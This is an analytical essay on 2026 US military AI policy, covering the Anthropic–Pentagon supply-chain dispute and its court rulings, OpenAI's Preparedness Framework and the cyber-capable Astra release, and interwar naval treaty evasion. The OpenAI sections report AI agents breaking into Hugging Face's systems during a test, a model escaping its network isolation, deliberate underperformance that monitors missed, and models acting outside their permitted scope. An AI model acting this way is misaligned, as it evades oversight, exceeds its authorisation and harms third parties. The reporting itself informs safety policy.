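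Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, sees more continuity than change, because both presidents wanted faster adoption with humans accountable for the results. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed. Horowitz is right about the stated aims, but the specific duties have changed a great deal. He also doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the accountability rules, given its view of executive power, and questions how the country benefits from losing access to a leading AI company's talent and technology. The one-year exceptions could only postpone that loss.

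Some outside groups objected, but Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, praised the order to update military AI policies and the plans to recruit more technical staff.

### What agencies have published since the deadlines

Several documents besides the revised Directive 3000.09 were due on 3 September 2026, including the new governance policy, the classified annex and a plan for computing facilities with a test range for national security AI. The testing methods were due on 3 October, along with a joint strategy for managing AI risk, new purchasing procedures and a training curriculum. As of early December 2026, brief news searches had found no public copy of any of them.

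Officials may still have met the deadlines. The annex was meant to be secret, and the testing methods only had to go by October to two White House officials, who would review them before any publication. Biden had ordered that the 2024 framework be made public as far as feasible, but Trump set no such requirement for the governance policy that will replace it.

The Committee on National Security Systems, chaired by a member of the National Security Council staff, must write the governance policy with the White House budget office. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump ordered the committee's re-establishment about a week after he signed NSPM-11. Reorganising it may have used up part of the 90 days.

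On 16 October the NSA (2026) and two civilian agencies released practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the ten practices are voluntary, apply to the training and evaluation of models, and carry out a recommendation from the AI Action Plan of July 2025. They are therefore not among the documents that NSPM-11 requires, although developers who follow them would notify the government of incidents.

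The Pentagon's software instruction of 8 September falls in the same period, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* does not link it to the memorandum. The instruction requires companies whose AI services help write proprietary Pentagon software to let designated authorities audit and monitor how people use those services. A similar right over the AI in fielded systems would support the vendor gate by helping officials detect changes that a vendor had not reported.

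The remaining documents are harder to find because a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The NSA's AI Security Center, which NSPM-11 assigns to work with private companies, now appears as the Super Intelligence Security Center, and the missing policies may have similar titles.

Agencies have moved faster on adoption. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the NSA planned to begin a reorganisation in October that includes a new AI centre, and that the Central Intelligence Agency has opened an office to deal with commercial partners. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach". Companies that supply these agencies still have no public definition of a material modification and no named official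 to ask for approval.

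## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits set by the developer

A company that sells AI to the military can write its own limits into the contract. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would kill without a human deciding to attack. When Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions in February 2026, the government ordered agencies to stop using Claude and designated the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since reached opposite results on that designation, under two different laws. The evidence in the case also shows that Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon was following the limits.

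### How the dispute began

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for these customers was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had never allowed the two forbidden uses. At first the department did not treat these exclusions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

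In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If he refused, the department would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

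Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

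Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach a deal. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed Claude from the Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform built by the software company Palantir.

### The supplier's case and the government's

Anthropic presented its refusal on autonomous weapons as an engineering judgement. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei told the department in January that his proposals "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave", and said he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. In his public statement, he described some uses as "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

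His case on surveillance rested only partly on reliability. Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more accurate model would not remove that second objection and might strengthen it.

The government argued that Anthropic should not decide how the military uses its models. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that a company may criticise the government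 and decline its business, but that the military faces operational uncertainty if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

The government has the stronger argument about authority. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. But a lawful use can still be beyond what the model can do reliably, and the Pentagon's own testing is supposed to determine whether it is. A developer knows its model's faults better than most customers do, although it may know little about the weapon or mission in which the customer uses the model.

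Both restrictions were limits on use rather than capability caps, since the Pentagon could use Claude at its full ability for everything else. Anthropic justified the limit on autonomous weapons by pointing to a lack of capability, but the court's account of the negotiations mentions no test score at which the company would have lifted it.

### Two laws and four rulings

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and refers to "any person" rather than an "adversary".

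| Date in 2026 | Court | What it ruled on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, Northern California | The § 3252 designation, and Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February | Preliminary injunction blocks all three |
| 8 April | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit | The § 4713 designation | Court declines to suspend it, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | District court, Northern California | The same three actions as in March | Anthropic wins on most claims |
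| 25 September | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit | The § 4713 designation | Court upholds it by two votes to one |

The March injunction restored the situation that existed before 27 February, leaving the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and change suppliers by lawful means. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

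In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, in violation of the Fifth. She also held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier who argues openly about contract terms is not a saboteur. The procedure was also faulty, because Michael wrote the risk assessment, which department rules assign to the intelligence under secretary, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claims against some agencies and its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

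A month later the D.C. Circuit majority read § 4713 more broadly. The judges wrote that Anthropic's motives might be noble, but that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable to fear that such a refusal during a live operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought § 4713 also requires malicious intent.

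The different wording of the two laws explains most of the conflict between the rulings, but it does not fully explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive, since Hegseth made both designations on the same day and on the same facts. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court concluded that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection with its public advocacy.

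Both results currently stand. A permanent injunction blocks the § 3252 designation and the wider orders, while the § 4713 designation lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own contracts and from contractors' work on them. Other federal agencies may still use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

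Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for this forecast. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its limits, because the four rulings decided how the government may treat a supplier, not whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

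### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has much weaker safeguards. A monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the usage policy for military users as "a purely contractual limit".

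Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the department or a main contractor as a finished model, and cannot access it, alter it or shut it down afterwards. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic's engineers have to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud providers test before it is approved for operations. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests. These arrangements stop Anthropic from interfering with the Pentagon's work, but also from knowing how the Pentagon uses the model.

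The government at first described the arrangements differently, with Michael declaring on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. A week later he had dropped that claim and warned instead about what the company might hide in a new version. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining worry has some substance, because test prompts cannot rule out a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, but this applies to every AI supplier the Pentagon has.

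An intermediary further separates the developer from the people using its model. An officer who used Claude through Maven worked with Palantir's software, and Anthropic supplied only one component. Palantir could have known which of its software's functions called Claude, but its ability to see individual missions, or to tell Anthropic about them, would have depended on its own access and on secrecy rules.

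A developer can ask how its model is being used, but the question can be held against it. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had already assured the department that he had no objection. Michael still cited the episode in his case for the designation.

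Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. If his account is right, this would have been an approval gate run by the supplier. Few commanders would accept such a gate in combat. Anthropic would also have learned little from it, since the company would have heard only about the uses the department chose to call about.

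The clearest evidence of how little Anthropic knew about the military's use of Claude came after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International has called the strike an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, including 120 children. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike. He said that if it had, the use would not have violated the company's limits.

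If a developer cannot find out whether its model played any part in one of the most closely examined attacks of a war, it is unlikely to notice a breach in routine work. The second part of Amodei's answer shows how narrow the limit was. It concerned weapons that act without a human decision, so staff could use Claude to help choose targets without breaking the contract, even if the choice was disastrous. Amodei's judgement also assumed that a person had made the final decision, which Anthropic could not confirm from its own records.

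### Why reading the prompts would not be enough

Even if Anthropic could read every prompt, it might not be able to tell when a user had crossed its limit on autonomous weapons. In a hypothetical case, a contractor's program sends a model an aerial photograph and asks it to mark any missile launchers. In one unit, an analyst studies each marked object for ten minutes and an officer decides whether to attack. In another, the program passes every object marked with more than 90% confidence directly to an armed drone. The second unit has crossed the limit, but the model receives the same photograph and question in both units and gives the same answer.

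Telling the units apart requires records of who approved the attack after the model answered, how long they took and which command released the weapon. The Pentagon and its contractors would hold those records. Prompts could reveal more about surveillance, because a request to track thousands of named people looks suspicious by itself. But a reader would often still need to know whether those people were Americans and how the agency had obtained the data.

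A developer could instead train the model to refuse forbidden tasks. Refusals work without monitoring, even on a network the developer cannot see. But a model that could not tell the two units apart would have to help both or refuse both, and refusing both would deny the Pentagon a use the contract allowed.

Refusals also worry customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence. The appeals court nonetheless treated Anthropic's built-in restrictions on Claude as support for excluding the company. Under that ruling, a developer that makes its limits effective gives the Pentagon a reason to drop it, but if it relies on the contract alone, it has to trust the customer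 to comply.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said that, as safeguards, it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety software around them and assign staff with security clearances to the work.

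OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's limit because it depends on the department's own policy, Directive 3000.09. That directive does not require a human in the loop, and if the Pentagon relaxed it further, the contract would become looser too. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed in place whatever the policy became. From the government's point of view, the dependence on policy is an advantage because elected leaders and their appointees keep control of the rule.

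OpenAI's safeguards would let it see more of how its model is used than Anthropic could. Software that runs beside the model can examine prompts as they arrive, and staff with security clearances can ask users what they are doing. This could catch an agency that openly asked for a profile of every protester in a city. But the cleared staff might be unable to tell even their uncleared colleagues what they had seen, let alone the public.

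In a memo to employees obtained by The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the issues, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the customer, so his accusation of dishonesty needs better evidence than his word. His doubts about the safeguards deserve more weight, because safety software that reads prompts has the same difficulty with the two units as the model.

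A supplier that does detect a breach could complain, block the request or withdraw, but NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts has made each of these riskier. Confirming that a person approved each attack is harder still, because OpenAI would need the Pentagon's own logs of weapon commands, matched to its model's answers.

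## Cyber-capable models: access opened in stages

Contract terms like Anthropic's and OpenAI's limit what a customer may do with a model. OpenAI also has an approval gate that depends on what a model can do. In August 2026 the company found that its next model, Astra, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. It paused part of the work, and within a month it released the model but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. This gate is closer to a capability cap than any of the Pentagon's, but OpenAI wrote the thresholds, applies them itself and can change them.

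### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The thresholds mark abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

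| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, and have safeguards against misuse before release and against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale internal use | Have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release, and "halt further development" until it has specified standards for them |

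The rule on halting development works like a temporary capability cap, because it applies at a stated level of ability, regardless of the model's intended use. But OpenAI can lift the halt by specifying adequate safeguards, and the framework has no third threshold above Critical. OpenAI explains in the framework's change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

OpenAI's testers try to measure latent capability. They give a version of the model that rarely refuses the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Some automated tests have a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold, but the final finding is a judgement based on all the evidence. The framework also covers updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The Pentagon's software and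 counter-drone rules of September 2026 have no trigger for such gains.

A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and need not wait for the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

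The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at the High level to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice." The requirement is as vague as the "low or manageable risk" standard in Hegseth's counter-drone memo.

### Astra, from the warning to the release

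On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had already compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the accident and the early results on Astra as reasons for slowing down. The capability threshold was therefore not the only reason for the pause, and a company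 without such an accident might have slowed down less.

By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold and many smaller jobs had not met the new requirements. The company estimated that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model.

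The designation rested partly on test scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tried it on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and produced working attacks. The threshold refers to "many" such systems, and OpenAI did not say how many that means. It could have argued that a browser and an operating system were too few, so it seems to have applied its own rule strictly here.

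It is less clear whether OpenAI obeyed the rule on halting development. In 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the document while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI could reply that the stricter requirements it set in August were the missing standards and that it had them before it made the formal designation, which is a fair reading of the text. But the company wrote those standards in a few weeks, with a finished product waiting, and outsiders cannot tell how much its wish to resume work influenced them.

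The safeguards improved in testing. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That left about one attempt in twelve on Astra for separate filters and monitors to catch. In a simulation with decoy targets and no production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised on 9 September, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

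### Who gets the advanced functions

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Ordinary customers got a version with extra safety checks, which OpenAI expected to obstruct some legitimate security work. A small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber tasks, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to customers of Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

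According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), when Daybreak's two tiers opened in August, Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offered a specialised model for confirming that a flaw is exploitable. The public version of Astra thus resembles the Wren, the invented drone with a function switched off. Its operating level is below its latent capability, and OpenAI can raise that level for a chosen customer by changing the safeguards around the same model.

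On 5 November, two months after the release, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised research into software flaws, and rated it Critical. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Daybreak Red customers received it first and that all approved customers in that tier would follow over the next few weeks. It scored 48.5% on OpenAI's test of exploiting specified flaws, against 32.1% for the specialised model it replaced. It acted outside its permitted scope in 0.07% of graded runs, down from 5.51%. These are OpenAI's own figures and have had little independent verification so far.

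OpenAI staged this release by user group. As it gained confidence in its safeguards, it admitted more users and gave them a stronger model, which is the opposite of what a capability cap would do.

OpenAI has also stopped work since the release. On 20 September a research model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The halt is evidence that OpenAI will stop after an incident, but little evidence of whether it would stop because of a test score alone.

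### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI said on 7 August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra. Safety organisations and government evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, depend on the developer for access before a release. The developer can decide which version they see and for how long.

The meaning of their results depends on the number of runs and the test conditions. One simulation the institute uses, "The Last Ones", requires a model to complete a 32-step attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished it in 7 of 10 attempts and the older GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If the two models were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about 7 times in 100. Ten runs can show that a model is sometimes able to complete the attack, but they are too few to measure its success rate precisely enough to enforce a cap of, say, 50%.

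The safeguards in place during a test matter as much as the number of runs. A test with the filters off measures what a thief with a copy of the model could do. A test of the public version measures what an ordinary customer could do, so an inspector who received only that version might rate Astra well below its real ability. A model could also hide its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, the monitors did not notice.

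### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Three days before signing NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order that gives the federal government a role in testing cyber-capable models before release. The NSA administers classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons* (DeCesare, 2026) explains that the results help determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The assessments may build on work by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which already tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

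A participating developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer may help choose these partners, who also get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) quotes requirements on nondisclosure and the protection and use of intellectual property, which should reassure companies about sharing such a valuable product.

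The government cannot use the order to block or delay a release. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), the order imposes no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits. The wait applies only to developers that choose to join. A company that wants federal contracts might still find it hard to refuse, especially after the government's treatment of Anthropic.

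A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). OpenAI needed 25 days to get from its public warning about Astra to its finding that the model was Critical, even with unlimited access and the engineers who built it. Government testers would have 30 days with a model they had not seen before, which would leave little time to check any repairs.

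Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it is voluntary, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. He is right that it cannot stop a determined developer, but it could give officials better evidence. Companies would find it harder to prepare a model for a classified test than for a public one, and officials could compare the result with the company's own rating. OpenAI supports the voluntary approach, but its announcements of 1 and 3 September do not mention a federal review of Astra.

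### Military users and a developer's gate

The ability that makes a Critical model too dangerous for unrestricted public use also makes it more valuable to a military cyber unit. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, and the June order offers the government access before other partners. The NSA both runs the benchmarks and gathers intelligence from foreign computer systems, so an evaluation meant to measure danger could also show its staff what they might do with the model. The rules on use that come with access would determine whether they could act on that knowledge.

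The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not require senior review of such a model. OpenAI's thresholds may be the only capability-based check before the model reaches a military user, and they are poorly suited to that job. One argument OpenAI accepts for releasing a dangerous model is that its users will not cause severe harm with it. That argument works for a bank testing its own network, but a cyber unit planning to disable an enemy's power grid may be acting lawfully and still intend damage on the scale OpenAI's framework exists to prevent. OpenAI would have to decide whether to object, knowing the consequences Anthropic faced when it objected.

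OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions require more than the usual argument that adversaries will not wait. But OpenAI only has to be safer than the less careful company, so several rounds of such adjustments could leave everyone with weak safeguards.

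In the gate's favour, OpenAI stopped some work when a model approached a stated level of capability, which none of the military programmes has publicly done. It also accepted delays and published a rating that it had commercial reasons to understate. But a Critical rating also has some commercial value, because it advertises the model's skill to security customers.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed something closer to an actual capability cap. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", and that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. According to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), all leading developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, so that careful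 companies would not lose business to careless ones. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Perplexity is easy to calculate but would not measure whether a model can break into a power station, so inspectors would also need to test specific skills. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their systems well enough. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra did worse on that criterion. The company also acknowledged that states increasingly treat advanced AI as part of their defence, which gives a government a reason to demand an exemption for its own models.

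## Treaties that limited weapon performance, and how they were evaded

States have capped the performance of their own weapons by treaty before. Between 1922 and 1936 the main naval powers limited the weight of warships and the size of their guns. From 1972 to 2002 the United States and the Soviet Union, and then Russia, restricted the missiles each side could use to shoot down the other's nuclear warheads. These treaties set ceilings, many of them numerical, unlike most of today's approval gates. Some governments declared false weights for their ships or designed them so that larger guns could be fitted later, and the Soviet Union encrypted data from its missile tests.

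### Limits in tons and inches

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first of three naval treaties in Washington in February 1922. It allowed the American and British fleets 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, and it limited individual ships. The other two treaties, signed in London, revised these caps. The limits below come from the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) and, for the London treaties, NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* and *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

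| | 1922 | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | No change | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if another power refused the lower limit) |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons, with two exceptions of up to 33,000; 8-inch guns | 6.1-inch guns on carriers of 10,000 tons or less | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | National totals for two classes, divided at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches | New ships limited to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns until 1943 |
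| Submarine | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns, as for cruisers | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns, with a few exceptions | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns |

Weight and calibre are only rough measures of how well a ship fights. A heavier ship can carry more armour and bigger engines, but neither measure reflects the crew's training or the accuracy of its gunnery. The treaty limits on weight and calibre also didn't cover torpedoes, so Japan could arm its cruisers heavily with them.

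The negotiators needed a common definition of weight, because a warship can take on thousands of tons of fuel before a voyage. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of the ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or spare boiler water. This avoided penalising navies that had to carry more fuel to cross oceans.

The 1922 treaty required each government to tell the others the standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draught (depth below the waterline) of each of its new battleships and carriers. The 1930 treaty extended this to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and added the calibre of the largest gun. Neither treaty allowed foreign officers to board the ships and check the figures.

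Some governments built larger ships than they declared. Italy's Zara-class cruisers displaced more than 11,000 tons against a limit of 10,000. Germany, which accepted similar limits in a 1935 agreement with Britain, declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons and built it at more than 41,000. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, points out that the 1922 treaty also redirected competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, whose numbers it did not limit.

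### Japan's Mogami class

By 1930 Japan had used up its allowance of twelve heavy cruisers, the class with guns above 6.1 inches (155 mm), but it could still build light cruisers, which had smaller guns. According to *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*, a page on the online warship reference Navypedia, Japan had 50,955 tons available for these until the end of 1936. The Naval Staff divided this into four ships of 8,500 tons, the Mogami class, and two of 8,450. Two of the Mogamis eventually reached 11,200 tons. If every ship had been counted at that weight, the allowance would have covered only four.

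The declared weight was unrealistic from the start. The navy wanted fifteen 155 mm guns, twelve torpedo tubes, protection against heavy-cruiser shells and a speed of 37 knots, and by 1931 the design had already reached 9,500 tons. The ships later grew heavier partly because the navy strengthened the hulls and added bulges for stability after a torpedo boat capsized in 1934 and a typhoon damaged the first two cruisers.

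Sources disagree about the real weight of the first two ships, but it can be estimated from their fully loaded weight. Navypedia lists them at the declared 8,500 tons standard and 13,758 tons fully loaded, with up to about 2,300 tons of oil. Standard displacement excludes fuel and spare boiler water. Subtracting the oil leaves roughly 11,500 tons, and spare boiler water cannot account for the 3,000 tons above the declared figure. Their standard displacement was therefore around 11,000 tons, about 30% more than Japan declared and above the 10,000-ton limit on any cruiser. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval-history blog, calls the class probably the worst violator of the tonnage rules.

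Other navies could have roughly checked the ship's displacement against its dimensions. *Mogami Class* (1942), an identification sheet from the US Division of Naval Intelligence, gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and a draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A solid block of that size would displace about 15,900 tons of seawater. A hull of 8,500 tons would fill 54% of the block, which is plausible for a fast cruiser, so the figures are consistent.

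But Navypedia gives a draught of 5.5 metres, or 18 feet. At that depth, a hull with the same block coefficient would displace about 10,400 tons. Length and beam are easy to see in an aerial photograph, while draught is under water and changes with the load. If the American sheet took its draught from Japan's declaration, that one false number was enough to make the whole set look plausible.

American analysts did not accept the official weight. Their October 1942 sheet lists 8,500 tons as "official" and 14,000 as "estimated". The estimate is far too high for standard displacement but close to the loaded weight. By that date, the limits had lapsed and the two countries were at war.

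The guns are a clearer case of latent capability. The Naval Staff had required that the yards be able to replace the triple 155 mm turrets quickly with twin 203 mm (8-inch) turrets. Japan made the change on all four ships in 1939 and 1940. Each went from fifteen guns to ten, but a shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its calibre, so a full salvo became about 50% heavier. According to NavWeaps, Japan reused the old turrets on ships including its Yamato-class battleships, and also completed the next two cruisers, the Tone class, with 8-inch guns. These six ships brought Japan's heavy cruiser fleet, once limited to twelve, to eighteen.

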